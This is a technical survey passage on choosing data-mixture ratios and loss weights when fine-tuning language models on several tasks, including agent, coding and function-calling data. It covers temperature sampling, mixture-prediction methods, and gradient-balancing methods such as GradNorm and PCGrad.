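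In the experiments on Qwen3-32B, the choice of data sources explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on held-out mixtures, while the number of sources explained 11%. Training on all seven types of data other than multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, raised multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%. Leaving out three of those types, including critiques of research methods, raised it to 34%. Critiques were the most harmful source for multi-hop accuracy at every model size tested.

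Transfer between two tasks could also be positive in one direction and negative in the other. Compared with training on an average source, training on definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points, but training on multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. A task-similarity score can't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. Siboni and Rostami needed only 24 short training runs, about 22 GPU-hours at 32B, to find most of the useful exclusions.

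These results apply to a target with no training examples of its own, and the scores come from an automatic comparison with machine-written answers. A team with data for all its tasks may see smaller effects. It also has to consider every task, because the mixtures chosen for one target scored an average of 2.4 points lower on the others than training on everything did.

*Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning* (Jung and Jung, 2026) tested 51 mixtures of five tasks. Training on one or two tasks worked best with little data, and training on three compatible tasks worked best with more data. Programming and mathematics helped each other, while programming and creative writing interfered with each other.

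### What carries over between agent tasks

Some transfer between tasks is the model learning to use the harness. In the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments, training on any of the 95 data sources raised the TBLite score from 1.3% to at least 4.6%, even when the tasks had little to do with terminals. When a model starts out unfamiliar with its harness, almost any data in the right format is likely to produce such gains, so they are not evidence that the tasks themselves are related.

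Training on work inside a whole project seems to matter more than training on writing code. In the ADP experiments, Qwen3-8B solved 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on two datasets of general coding conversations, compared with 11.0% after training on SWE-smith. Programming-contest tasks also ranked near the bottom of the 95 sources. In controlled tests on 50 of the easier SWE-bench problems, *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) also found that training on writing documentation inside a project transferred better to code repair than training on writing standalone scripts. Removing the file-editing actions from another training task caused a large drop in performance.

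Training on longer agent runs also helps. Raoof and colleagues compared two training sets of about 145 million tokens, one of runs with at least five turns and the other a random sample. Training on the longer runs gave 24.7% on SWE-bench Verified, against 19.3% for the random sample. For the imagined team, this suggests that single function calls will do little for software repair, but long sequences of dependent calls might do more.

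Data sources may rank differently for RL than for SFT. A set of short Python exercises ranked 85th of 95 for SFT but was the best of eight sources when Raoof and colleagues used it for RL.

Fine-tuning on agent data may also require some general data. *ZGCM-1* reports that fine-tuning on agent runs alone made the model's interactions less reliable. When a pooled model outperforms an agent specialist, some of the difference may therefore come from retaining ordinary language skills, so a specialist trained with some general data would be a fairer baseline.

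### Training the component skills first

A team can also train on related tasks in sequence. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first trained a 72B model on separate parts of software repair, then taught it to work as an agent. The parts come from Agentless, a fixed procedure in which the model finds the relevant file, writes a fix and writes a test, each in a single reply. With separate steps, it is easier to tell which one failed than in an agent run of dozens of turns.

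In preparation, the model trained first on about 150 billion tokens of code changes, project histories and synthetic examples, then on worked solutions by another reasoning model. Finally, RL rewarded it for fixes that passed the tests and for tests that failed on the broken code but passed on the repaired code. The resulting model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified under the fixed procedure with 40 candidate fixes and 40 tests per problem, and 48.0% with one of each.

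Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the prepared 72B model on SWE-smith's 5,016 agent runs, and it solved 48.6% of the problems as an agent in a single attempt. SWE-agent-LM-32B, trained on the same runs, had solved 40.2%, but it is less than half the size. A fairer comparison is with the original 72B model, which had the same fine-tuning without the preparation. It succeeded in 578 of 1,500 attempts (39%), against 718 (48%) for the prepared model. The lead therefore comes from the preparation and not just the larger size.

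The preparation also greatly reduced the number of recorded agent runs needed. With about 100 runs, the prepared model matched the best single-attempt score that the original model reached with all 5,016. Much of this reduction came from the first stage, since a model with only that stage caught up with the fully prepared one once it had 200 runs. The preparation did not reduce computation, because the first stage alone used several hundred times as many tokens as the full set of agent runs.

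More recent work found smaller gains after much heavier fine-tuning. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) added an intermediate training stage to two NVIDIA models, using software projects, code changes and a small share of agent runs. They then gave each model, with and without this stage, the same SFT on 100 billion tokens. The added stage raised SWE-bench Verified scores from 60.7% to 64.5% on a 30B model and from 72.9% to 74.3% on a 120B model, though the second gain is small enough to be noise.

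The agent runs made up a tenth of the data but accounted for most of the improvement. In a shorter experiment on the 30B model, the score after SFT was 59.7% without the intermediate stage, 60.5% with the stage but without agent runs, and 63.5% with the full stage. Singhal and colleagues drew the agent runs from more than ten harnesses because runs from a single harness transfer poorly to others. Both models improved in every harness tested, which matters when users choose their own.

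## Choosing the data-mixture ratios

A team that pools several tasks has to decide how much of the training data each task should contribute. The agent runs in Singhal and colleagues' experiment show that a small share can be enough for one kind of data.

### Four simple schemes

Besides sampling in proportion to size, a team can give every dataset an equal share or cap the largest ones. A cap counts every dataset above some limit as if it had exactly that many items, so a very large dataset cannot crowd out the rest. Temperature sampling moves smoothly between proportional and equal shares. If dataset i has nᵢ items, its share is

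pᵢ = nᵢ^(1/T) / (n₁^(1/T) + n₂^(1/T) + … + n_K^(1/T))

T = 1 gives proportional shares, and the shares approach equality as T grows. (This T is unrelated to the temperature setting used when a model writes.)

Suppose a team has one set of 900,000 items and another of 100,000, and trains on a million draws. At T = 2, the formula weights each set by the square root of its size, about 949 and 316. That is a ratio of 3 to 1, so about 750,000 draws come from the larger set and 250,000 from the smaller.

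| Scheme | Shares | Passes over the large set | Passes over the small set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (T = 1) | 90/10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| T = 2, or a cap of 300,000 | 75/25 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| T = 5 | 61/39 | 0.68 | 3.9 |
| Equal (T → ∞) | 50/50 | 0.56 | 5.0 |

Equal shares leave almost half of the large set unused, while the model sees each small-set item five times. If the team trains until the model has seen the whole large set once, it sees each small-set item three times at T = 2 and nine times with equal shares. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work on pre-training (the first training on general text), which found that up to about four passes over the same data were as useful as new data, with diminishing returns after that.

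With two datasets, a cap and a temperature can give the same shares. With more, a cap shrinks only the datasets above it, whereas a temperature reduces the relative size differences among all of them. A team can also cap a type of example within each dataset. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) limits examples whose first turn contains no tool call to 5% of each public source.

Others set the shares by hand. For the Agent Data Protocol collection, Song and colleagues gave each dataset a multiplier, from 0.001 for the one with a million items to 3 for SWE-Gym, which has roughly 500 runs.

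### When the stated ratio is not the effective one

A mixture ratio usually counts examples, but SFT software often averages the loss over tokens, so a long run counts for more than a short one. If ℓᵢ is the average number of tokens per example on which the software computes the loss, task i's effective share is

pᵢℓᵢ / (p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + … + p_Kℓ_K)

Song and colleagues count an average of 26.8 rounds per repair run in SWE-smith and 1.0 per synthetic browsing demonstration in Synatra, another dataset. If a team samples the two datasets equally often and every round has the same number of tokens, SWE-smith supplies 26.8/27.8, or 96%, of the training signal.

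Song and colleagues' coding pool, which leaves out Synatra, has a milder form of the same imbalance. Going by their dataset sizes, multipliers and average run lengths, repair runs make up about a third of the pool's examples but about 70% of its rounds. This is another reason to suspect that the pool's gain on SWE-bench Verified came from repair data rather than variety.

The imbalance also occurs in ordinary instruction data. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Xing, 2025) drew equal numbers of items from the six domains of Tulu 3, an open SFT collection. Token shares ranged from 6% for safety to 33% for general conversation.

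There are three remedies, each with a cost:

- Set the ratio in tokens, by making pᵢ proportional to the desired share divided by ℓᵢ. In the example above, the team would draw about 27 Synatra items for every repair run. Using all 5,000 repair runs once would take 134,000 Synatra items, and the dataset has only 99,900.
- Average the loss within each example first, then across examples. Every run then counts equally, but one round of a 27-round repair counts for a twenty-seventh of a single-round demonstration.
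- Average the loss within each task, then combine the tasks with explicit loss weights. This fixes the shares directly, at the price of noisier gradients when a batch contains few examples of a task.

Neither tokens nor items are clearly the better unit for balancing tasks. Averaged over six benchmarks, giving each task equal tokens scored 1.4 points higher than giving each task equal items on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.4 points higher on Llama-3.1-70B, but 0.9 points lower on Qwen2.5-32B. Token share only approximates a task's influence on training, because tokens that the model already predicts well add little to the gradient. A team should still at least log each task's token share, since it may otherwise believe it has tested a balanced mixture when it has not.

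### Predicting a good mixture from small runs

Training a full model on every candidate mixture takes a lot of compute, so prediction methods replace most of those runs with small ones. They test several mixtures on a small model or a small amount of data, fit a function that predicts the results from the mixture ratios, and choose the ratios with the best predicted result.

*RegMix* (2024) chooses pre-training mixture ratios with a regression on many tiny proxy models. ZTE's NebulaL0 Post-Training Team (2026), in *NebulaExp-8B*, applied the same idea to supervised fine-tuning. The team first gave Qwen3-8B-Base some basic reasoning training, then briefly fine-tuned copies of it on different mixtures of mathematics, code and science. They used a regression to predict the average benchmark gain from the three shares. The best predicted mixture was 60% mathematics, 20% code and 20% science,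 and a further run confirmed the prediction. Every mixture tested beat training on any one domain alone. The prediction error was large at first and fell as the team added mixtures.

An early benchmark score gave a misleading picture of how mathematics data affected programming. The model trained only on mathematics scored a low 14.83 on LiveCodeBench, so the team at first held back from increasing the share of mathematics. The team then found that the test software could not extract the model's code blocks because they were badly formatted. Adding some code data largely fixed the formatting, after which more mathematics helped.

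*Data Mixing Laws* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the general-purpose regression with a specific formula for the loss on domain i:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + bᵢ · exp(tᵢ₁p₁ + tᵢ₂p₂ + … + tᵢ_K p_K)

Here cᵢ and bᵢ are constants, and tᵢⱼ measures how data from domain j affects the loss on domain i. A more negative tᵢⱼ means that data from domain j lowers that loss more. The formula does not include the amount of data, so a fit at one budget does not automatically apply to another.

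Li and colleagues put the amount of data into their formula for SFT. Let N be the total number of training tokens and Nᵢ = pᵢN the number from domain i. Their estimate of the validation loss on domain i is

Lᵢ = Cᵢ · (Nᵢ + kᵢ(N − Nᵢ)^αᵢ)^(−βᵢ) + Eᵢ

The expression in the large brackets is the effective amount of data for domain i, which is the domain's own tokens plus an allowance for what the model learns about it from other domains' tokens. The domain's loss falls towards a floor, Eᵢ, as a power of that amount. The best mixture minimises the sum of the domains' losses. That sum is convex, so standard software finds the minimum easily.

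To fit the formula, Li and colleagues train one model on equal amounts of every domain. They then retrain with one domain at a time changed to a third, a half, twice and three times its original size. For K domains that makes 1 + 4K runs, or 13 for three domains. With their sample of 660,000 tokens per domain, the 13 runs use about 29 million tokens. A grid of 21 mixtures at 200 million tokens each would use 4.2 billion.

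With the published values for Llama-3.2-3B, the formula gives roughly 41% general instructions, 26% mathematics and 33% code. Those shares change by less than a percentage point between 5 million and 200 million tokens. Transfer hardly affects them, because under the fitted values 1.32 million tokens from the other two domains are equivalent to only about 340 tokens of instruction data.

However, that estimate of transfer is weak. Each domain has five unknowns and only five measured losses. The fit also holds the amount of other data fixed while one domain varies, so kᵢ and αᵢ affect it only through a single constant, and the experiment cannot separate them. There is better evidence that the formula describes diminishing returns within each domain than that it measures how much domains help each other.

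Across four models and three budgets, the predicted mixtures nevertheless had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) only 0.66% higher on average than the best mixtures in the grid. Their gains over simple schemes were less consistent. The table gives averages over six benchmarks after training on Tulu 3, with the total data held fixed.

| Model | Proportional to size | Equal tokens | Equal items | Predicted mixture |
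|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.1 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.4 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 68.0 |

The predicted ratios beat equal token shares by 0.2 to 1.3 points and proportional shares by 0.3 to 3.6 points. On the 70B model, the lead over proportional shares comes entirely from one programming benchmark, HumanEval, where the predicted ratios scored 68.3 and proportional shares 44.5. Over the other five benchmarks, proportional shares were ahead.

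The same model's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell from 65.3 to 51.2, even though the predicted mixture raised the share of instruction-following data from 2% to 16%. No new examples were available, so training repeated the existing ones more than seven times, and Li and colleagues suspect overfitting. Qwen2.5-32B improved on IFEval, so heavy repetition does not always lower the score.

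A lower validation loss did not always mean better benchmark scores. On a second collection, Orca, the predicted mixture gave Llama-3.1-70B the lowest average perplexity of the four schemes but a benchmark average of 54.8, against 57.2 for proportional shares. Li and colleagues attribute this to validation data that did not resemble the benchmarks. For agent work, a team would therefore need validation tasks close to the ones it cares about.

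### Using the similarity between tasks

Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities*, avoid trying out mixtures at all. They fine-tune one model per task and test how well each model predicts the other tasks' answers. In one version of the method, the similarity of tasks i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = ½ · [average of log(Pᵢ/Pⱼ) on task j's examples + average of log(Pⱼ/Pᵢ) on task i's examples]

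where Pᵢ is the probability that the model trained on task i gives to the correct answer. If each model does nearly as well on the other's task as the model trained for it, both averages are near zero. If each does much worse, S is strongly negative. The mixture then maximises

β · Σᵢ Sᵢpᵢ − (λ/2) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Sᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ

where Sᵢ is the sum of task i's similarities to all the tasks. The first term favours tasks that resemble many others, and the second penalises putting large shares on tasks that duplicate each other. The ratio of β to λ sets the balance between the two, and Chanda and colleagues used 20 and 10.

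They tested the method on a pool of 309 tasks, using Qwen2-7B and Llama-2-7B with budgets of 25,000 and 50,000 examples. Averaged over six benchmarks, this version scored 1.5 to 2.2 points above equal shares and 1.5 to 2.3 points above proportional shares. The largest gain over equal shares was on Qwen2-7B with 25,000 examples, and about three-quarters of it came from IFEval. Equal and proportional shares scored within 0.8 points of each other in all four settings.

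Computing the similarities took about 16 GPU-hours, and the team can reuse them for any budget. The method suits a pool of hundreds of small tasks better than the choice between repair, browsing and function calling. In that choice, the three similarities provide little information, and the decision depends mostly on how much data each task needs.

A team that has already trained specialists can use them for a rougher search over data mixtures. *Merge to Mix* (2025) averages the weights of models trained on single datasets and uses the merged model to approximate one trained on the pooled data, so testing another combination of datasets requires no further training. However, the method only selects which datasets to include, not their ratios, and the approximation can be inaccurate.

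### How much the ratio matters

Moderate changes in the ratio often move an average score by only a point or two. On Qwen3-8B-Base, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports general-reasoning averages of 41.3, 42.0 and 42.6 for three mixing ratios. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

Data mixtures that earn similar average rewards can differ more in how consistently they succeed. *HabitusMem* (2026) trained a model to keep notes on a user's preferences for an agent to read, and compared three mixtures that differed in how often they repeated each of four kinds of example. When Qwen was the agent, all three earned average rewards between 0.32 and 0.34, but the share of tasks that succeeded on every attempt was 13% for one mixture and 24% for another. The mixture with the lowest share had earned the highest average reward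 when DeepSeek was the agent.

Training on mixed data can also improve some tasks while badly hurting others. In *SoFT* (2026), ordinary SFT on mixed agent data scored highest of the methods compared on a terminal benchmark and a coding benchmark. But it cut the score on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, from 40.2 to 21.1, and on a set of customer-service tasks from 48.3 to 35.0. A team that checked only the coding score would have missed these losses.

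ZTE's results show that a mixed dataset can serve several domains with less data for each. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 150,000 examples, divided in proportion to how much each domain had raised the benchmark average when used alone. The set contained 44,000 mathematics examples, 17,000 code examples and 89,000 general text examples. The resulting model scored 44.2 on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest and 23.7 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 42.5 and 23.4 for specialists trained on 100,000 examples from a single domain.

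The mixed model averaged 4.4 points higher overall than the mathematics specialist, but about three-quarters of that lead comes from one logic-puzzle benchmark. *NebulaExp-8B* acknowledges that the general text may have contained similar puzzles. Correcting the data had a comparable effect without changing the ratio: removing the 7% of examples with wrong answers from a 100,000-example set raised the AIME 2025 score by 7.1 points and the AIME 2024 score by 3.8.

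The best mixture after SFT may not be the best after RL. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned several versions of a model that handles text, sound and video, then applied the same RL to each using multiple-choice questions.

| Data used for SFT | Average after SFT | Average after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions only | 39.9 | 49.4 |
| Mixed with open-ended questions | 44.0 | 46.3 |
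| Mixed with general reasoning | 43.4 | 47.9 |

The order reversed completely. The RL used only multiple-choice questions, so it may have favoured the model that had already been trained only on such questions. Even so, a team planning an RL stage should keep more than one SFT mixture until it has seen the RL results.

### Whether the best ratio carries over

In an early study, *How Abilities in Large Language Models Are Affected by Supervised Fine-Tuning Data Composition* (2023), Dong, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics, code and chat data. Chat ability levelled off after about a thousand examples, while mathematics and code kept improving with more data. Pooling the domains helped when data were scarce but caused conflicts when data were plentiful. If domains improve at different rates, the best share for each should depend on the data budget.

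In grid searches by Li and colleagues, the best of the 21 mixtures changed between 5 million, 20 million and 200 million tokens. Models of different sizes from the same family responded similarly to changes in the mixture, which suggests that a smaller model from the same family is a better test model than an unrelated model of the right size.

Repetition explains a large part of why the best ratio changes with the training budget, at least in pre-training. If a dataset of n tokens makes up a share p of a run of N tokens, the run passes over that dataset pN/n times. Zhou and colleagues mixed WikiText, 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles, with an almost unlimited supply of web pages, and measured the loss on held-out WikiText. For a model of 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best share of WikiText was 15%, or nearly five passes.

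In a pilot with a sixteenth of the full run's tokens, the best share of WikiText appeared to be 100%. Even at that share, the pilot went through the articles only twice, so it did not show the overfitting that would occur in a full run. Zhou and colleagues corrected this by also cutting WikiText to a sixteenth of its size, so that each share meant the same number of passes in the pilot as in the full run. The pilot's best share was then within 10 percentage points of the full run's.

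Each pilot run used about 6% of the full budget, so trying ten mixtures uses about 60% of the budget for a full run. The correction failed for the smallest model (30 million parameters), which needed about 24 passes at full scale and had too little distinct text to learn from in the pilot.

The best share also fell with model size, from 35% for a model of 124 million parameters to 15% for the two largest. Larger models learn more from each pass over the data and overfit sooner, so a share of scarce data chosen by testing a small model will tend to be too high for a larger one. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports the same trend with training length. The best share of a small music dataset in pre-training fell from 10% to 5% and then to 2% as the run grew longer.

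*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) searched for the best share of three kinds of machine-written text across model sizes and budgets, and found that how this share changed depended on the kind of text. The best share stayed near 30% for high-quality rephrased web pages, fell from about 50% towards 30% for text rewritten as questions and answers, and rose from under 5% for textbook-style text.

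Small test models of different sizes have also produced contradictory ratios. *RegMix* notes that DoReMi, an earlier method that sets the ratios using one small model, assigned 67% to a web dataset when that model had 280 million parameters and less than 20% when it had 1 billion. RegMix's own predictions were similar with test models of 1 million and 60 million parameters, but this shows stability only at tiny sizes. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that such models are too undertrained to give accurate results for mathematics and code. Agent tasks that a tiny model never completes would be even harder to test this way, because every mixture would score zero.

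For SFT, a team can usually run short tests on the model it intends to train, so it has to correct only for the amount of data, not for model size.

### A procedure for a small number of tasks

The team with 60,000 function calls, 30,000 repairs and 10,000 browsing runs has only three tasks to mix, so it can use a few well-chosen training runs to learn most of what it would learn from a prediction method.

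1. Establish a baseline. Remove examples with wrong answers, count the trained tokens in each dataset, and train on the pool in proportion to size. Score each task separately, alongside the starting model and the specialists. If the pooled model already matches the specialists, the ratio needs no further work.

2. Run a coarse sweep. Three useful mixtures, measured in examples, are 60/30/10 (proportional), 47/33/19 (T = 2) and equal thirds. A fourth can give half the data to the task that is furthest behind its specialist. Record the token shares of each. To save money, train on a tenth of the planned draws from a random tenth of every dataset, which keeps the number of passes the same. With 100,000 draws and equal shares, the full run would pass over the browsing data 3.3 times, and so would a pilot with 10,000 draws from 1,000 browsing runs.

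3. Plot a curve for each task. Score held-out tasks at several checkpoints and compare the curves across mixtures. If a task's score rises whenever its share does, it needs more data or a larger share. If it peaks early and then falls while the other tasks are still improving, the model is probably overfitting to repeated examples, and new examples will help more than a larger share. If it stays flat across all the mixtures, the team can safely give some of its share to another task.

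4. Decide in advance when to stop. One reasonable limit is two rounds of four runs, with an earlier stop if the best two mixtures differ by less than two training seeds of the same mixture do. Between mixtures that close, choose the one whose weakest task is strongest relative to its specialist. Then train that mixture and the proportional baseline at full size, and run the test tasks once on each. If the chosen mixture does not beat the baseline there, keep the baseline.

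## Weighting the losses and handling conflicting gradients

After choosing a mixture ratio, a team can still change each task's influence on the model by weighting its loss. The weights can stay fixed for the whole run or change automatically during training. Other methods leave the losses alone and modify the tasks' gradients where they conflict.

### Why equal weights can fail

The simplest problem is that task losses can be in different units. A distance error is a hundred times larger in centimetres than in metres, and so is its gradient. *GradNorm* (Chen et al., 2017) tested two artificial tasks that were alike except that one had outputs a hundred times larger. With equal loss weights, the task with larger outputs dominated training and kept the network from learning the other.

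Language-model tasks all use the same kind of loss, but they differ in noise. A function call in a fixed format has few acceptable continuations, so its loss can fall close to zero. A programmer can explain a bug fix in many ways, so the loss on the explanation stays high however well the model has learned to repair code.

Tasks also differ in how fast they converge. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MFTCoder*, fine-tuned one model on five programming tasks and found that code completion converged much faster than writing unit tests. Any checkpoint they picked was undertrained on some tasks or overfitted on others. (Joint RL has further causes of unequal gradients, which the next section covers.)

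### Adjusting the weights during training

With fixed weights, the software adds up the weighted losses, computes one gradient and takes one step, however many tasks there are. This does not by itself balance the tasks, and the only extra work is choosing the weights.

**Uncertainty weighting** learns the weights along with the model. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, give each task a noise level σᵢ. For tasks that predict categories, such as tokens, training minimises approximately

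L₁/σ₁² + log σ₁ + L₂/σ₂² + log σ₂ + …

A larger σᵢ reduces the task's influence, and the logarithm stops σᵢ from growing without limit. For a given loss Lᵢ, the total is lowest when σᵢ² = 2Lᵢ, so the loss weight 1/σᵢ² is then 1/(2Lᵢ). The method therefore equalises the weighted losses. If function calls have a loss of 0.2 and repairs have a loss of 0.6, their weights are 2.5 and 0.83 respectively.

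That is sensible if the repair loss is high because the text is unpredictable, but wrong if it is high because the model hasn't learned the task yet. The formula treats both cases the same.

Uncertainty weighting adds one learned number per task. In a test on street scenes, Kendall and colleagues report a depth error of 0.53 pixels with learned weights and 0.57 with the best fixed pair of weights they tried. However, every run used the same learning rate, and uncertainty weighting also changes the overall size of the steps, which may explain some of the gain. Chen and colleagues found that the weights could grow too large as the losses fell, so training started fast and then deteriorated.

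**GradNorm** balances the sizes of the gradients. Let Gᵢ be the length of the gradient of wᵢLᵢ, usually measured only on the last layer that the tasks share. The target for each task is

Gᵢ → (average of all the G's) × rᵢ^α

Here rᵢ is the fraction of the task's starting loss that remains, divided by the average of that fraction over all tasks. A task that learns slowly has a large rᵢ and so gets a larger target. α controls how strongly the method evens out the tasks' learning speeds, and at α = 0 it only makes the gradients equally long. After each step, the method adjusts the loss weights slightly to bring the gradient lengths closer to their targets, then rescales the weights to a constant sum.

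Suppose two tasks have gradient lengths of 4 and 1, and their losses have fallen to 40% and 80% of their starting values. The average gradient length is 2.5. Dividing each loss percentage by their average, 60%, gives r values of 0.67 and 1.33. With α = 1, the target gradient lengths are 1.67 and 3.33, so the first task's weight falls and the second's rises.

On a set of indoor photographs, GradNorm lowered the error on all three tasks compared with equal weights. Fixed weights taken from a GradNorm run did about as well, with slightly lower errors on two tasks and a slightly higher one on the third. Measuring the gradients at only one layer added about 5% to the training time.

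**FAMO**, from *FAMO* (2023), aims for equal proportional falls in the losses without computing a separate gradient for each task. It keeps a score ξᵢ for each task and converts the scores into positive shares zᵢ that add up to 1. The model then takes a step along the sum of zᵢ/Lᵢ times each task's gradient. If dᵢ is the resulting fall in the logarithm of task i's loss, the score changes to

ξᵢ − β · [zᵢ(dᵢ − d̄) + γξᵢ]

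where d̄ is the average fall, weighted by the shares, β is a step size and γ pulls the scores back towards equality. If one loss drops by 10% and another by 2%, the second task's share rises. Memory and time per step stay constant as the number of tasks grows.

### Projecting conflicting gradients

PCGrad, which *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced, changes the gradients directly. Two gradients conflict when their product g₁ · g₂ is negative. In that case PCGrad removes from each one the part that points against the other:

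g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

where ‖g₂‖ is the length of g₂. It does the same for g₂ and adds up the results. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they were.

Take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), whose product is −1. The plain sum is (0, 1). Its product with g₁ is 0, so to a first approximation a step along it brings task 1 no progress. PCGrad instead computes

g₁′ = (1, 0) + ½ · (−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

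g₂′ = (−1, 1) + 1 · (1, 0) = (0, 1)

which add up to (0.5, 1.5). The products with the original gradients are now 0.5 for task 1 and 1 for task 2, so both tasks improve.

But (0.5, 1.5) equals 2g₁ + 1.5g₂, so PCGrad has in effect reweighted the losses. Fixed weights of 0.57 and 0.43 would have given the same direction at this step. The new step is 58% longer than the plain-sum step. If it were scaled to the same length, task 2 would progress 63% as fast as with the plain sum, so part of task 1's progress comes from slowing task 2.

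*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to multiplying each task's gradient by a factor of 1 or more. With three or more tasks the factors are partly random, because PCGrad makes its projections in random order.

PCGrad can also stop too early. If g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 0), both projected gradients are zero and training stops, although a step along the plain sum would still lower the total loss. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks.

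PCGrad stores a full gradient for every task. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient at two bytes per number takes 16 gigabytes, so three take 48. How much PCGrad slows training depends on whether the tasks share examples. In image benchmarks, each picture often has a label for every task, so each task needs its own gradient from the same pictures. With 40 such tasks, Kurin and colleagues found PCGrad about 35 times slower than equal weights. A text example usually belongs to one task, so computing separate gradients adds less time, but still some.

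### The case for fixed weights

PCGrad and the other methods amount to changing the weights during training, so they are worth using only if changing weights do better than well-chosen constant ones. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested this by mapping the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot improve on one task without getting worse on another. If the losses were convex (bowl-shaped), each point on the front could be reached with some set of fixed weights, and no other method could do better. Neural network losses are not convex, so experiments are needed to find out whether changing the weights helps.

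Xin and colleagues trained small models to translate English into French and one other language. They weighted the two tasks through sampling, testing nine shares for French from 10% to 90% and six learning rates for each share, for a total of 54 runs per language pair. They then trained models with PCGrad, GradNorm and three other specialised methods, tuning the learning rate over the same grid.

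For French with Chinese and French with German, every specialised method fell on the trade-off curve traced by the fixed weights. In most runs, the methods' weights barely changed. The results differed for French with Romanian because Romanian had only 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. A fixed split near 30% Romanian and 70% French gave the best test results on both languages. The specialised methods stayed close to equal weights and did significantly worse.

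Computing separate gradients for two tasks slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. Using the extra computation to train a model four times as deep, with fixed loss weights, gave better results on both tasks at about 5.5 steps a second.

Kurin and colleagues defended an even simpler baseline, weighting all losses equally. They added standard protections against overfitting, such as stopping early and penalising large parameters, and tuned these for each method. No specialised method consistently beat equal weights on three image benchmarks or on two sets of simulated robot tasks. With 50 robot tasks, a run with equal weights took about 15 hours, while PCGrad took more than a week. The specialised methods mainly delayed overfitting, which suggests that protections that need less computation can replace them.

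Xin and colleagues attribute the gains reported in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. On a benchmark of 40 facial attributes, published error rates for fixed weights ranged from 8.7% to 10.0%, and those for PCGrad covered almost the same range. In their translation experiments, results varied six to seven times as much across just three widely spaced learning rates as across random seeds.

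The two studies disagree about how carefully a team must choose fixed weights. On Cityscapes, a set of street images, the loss for labelling objects is about ten times the loss for depth. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive there, but Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models gave the labelling task a weight below 0.2. On the image benchmarks where they reported repetitions, Kurin and colleagues ran each method only three to ten times, so modest differences could exist despite the overlapping error bars. The evidence against the specialised methods is therefore stronger than the evidence for equal weights.

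### Finding the weights without a full search

Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their grid search takes too much computation for ordinary use. Varying the weights in steps of a tenth gives 9 possible sets for two tasks, 36 for three and 84 for four, before any search over learning rates.

Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, searched for loss weights with population-based training instead of a grid. They trained 12 models in parallel with different loss weights. Every five epochs, they replaced the worst quarter of the models with copies of the best quarter and made small random changes to the copies' loss weights. They then trained a new model from scratch with the loss weights the search had found.

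On six styles of image, such as photographs and sketches, the search raised average accuracy from 46.8% with equal weights to 48.0%. PCGrad reached 42.8%. Accuracy rose by 4.8 points on photographs but fell by 1.6 on sketches. With a wider network, the average gain over equal weights shrank to 0.4 points, and on facial attributes it was negligible.

The search still takes about as much compute as 12 training runs, in addition to the final run. A team can reduce this by searching on a smaller model, because Royer and colleagues found that the ranking of loss weights changed little with model size within a family. This shortcut may fail when training repeats a small text dataset many times, as in Zhou and colleagues' WikiText experiments.

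*AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) chooses the loss weights within a single run. For the first 20% of training, it records each task's loss and gradient, and every 50 steps it calculates which weights would have balanced the tasks best over that window. It then averages the last ten sets of weights and keeps that average fixed for the remaining 80%.

The most successful measure of balance was the condition number of the weighted gradients, which is the ratio of their combined strength in the strongest direction to that in the weakest. For two tasks, it equals 1 when the gradients have the same length and are at right angles. Loss weights cannot change the angle, so choosing weights to lower the condition number mostly evens out the lengths.

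The table gives the average percentage change in performance relative to separate models, where a positive number means pooling helped. Cityscapes and the indoor dataset NYUv2 have three tasks each, and NuScenes, a large driving dataset, has two.

| Method | Cityscapes | NYUv2 | NuScenes | Time per step (equal weights = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −10.6 | −1.0 | −1.1 | 1.0 |
| Best of 20 fixed sets | +1.4 | +6.7 | +0.4 | 1.0, for each of 20 runs |
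| Uncertainty weighting | −5.7 | +3.1 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| GradNorm | −12.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| PCGrad | −10.1 | +1.0 | −4.4 | 1.6 to 2.6 |
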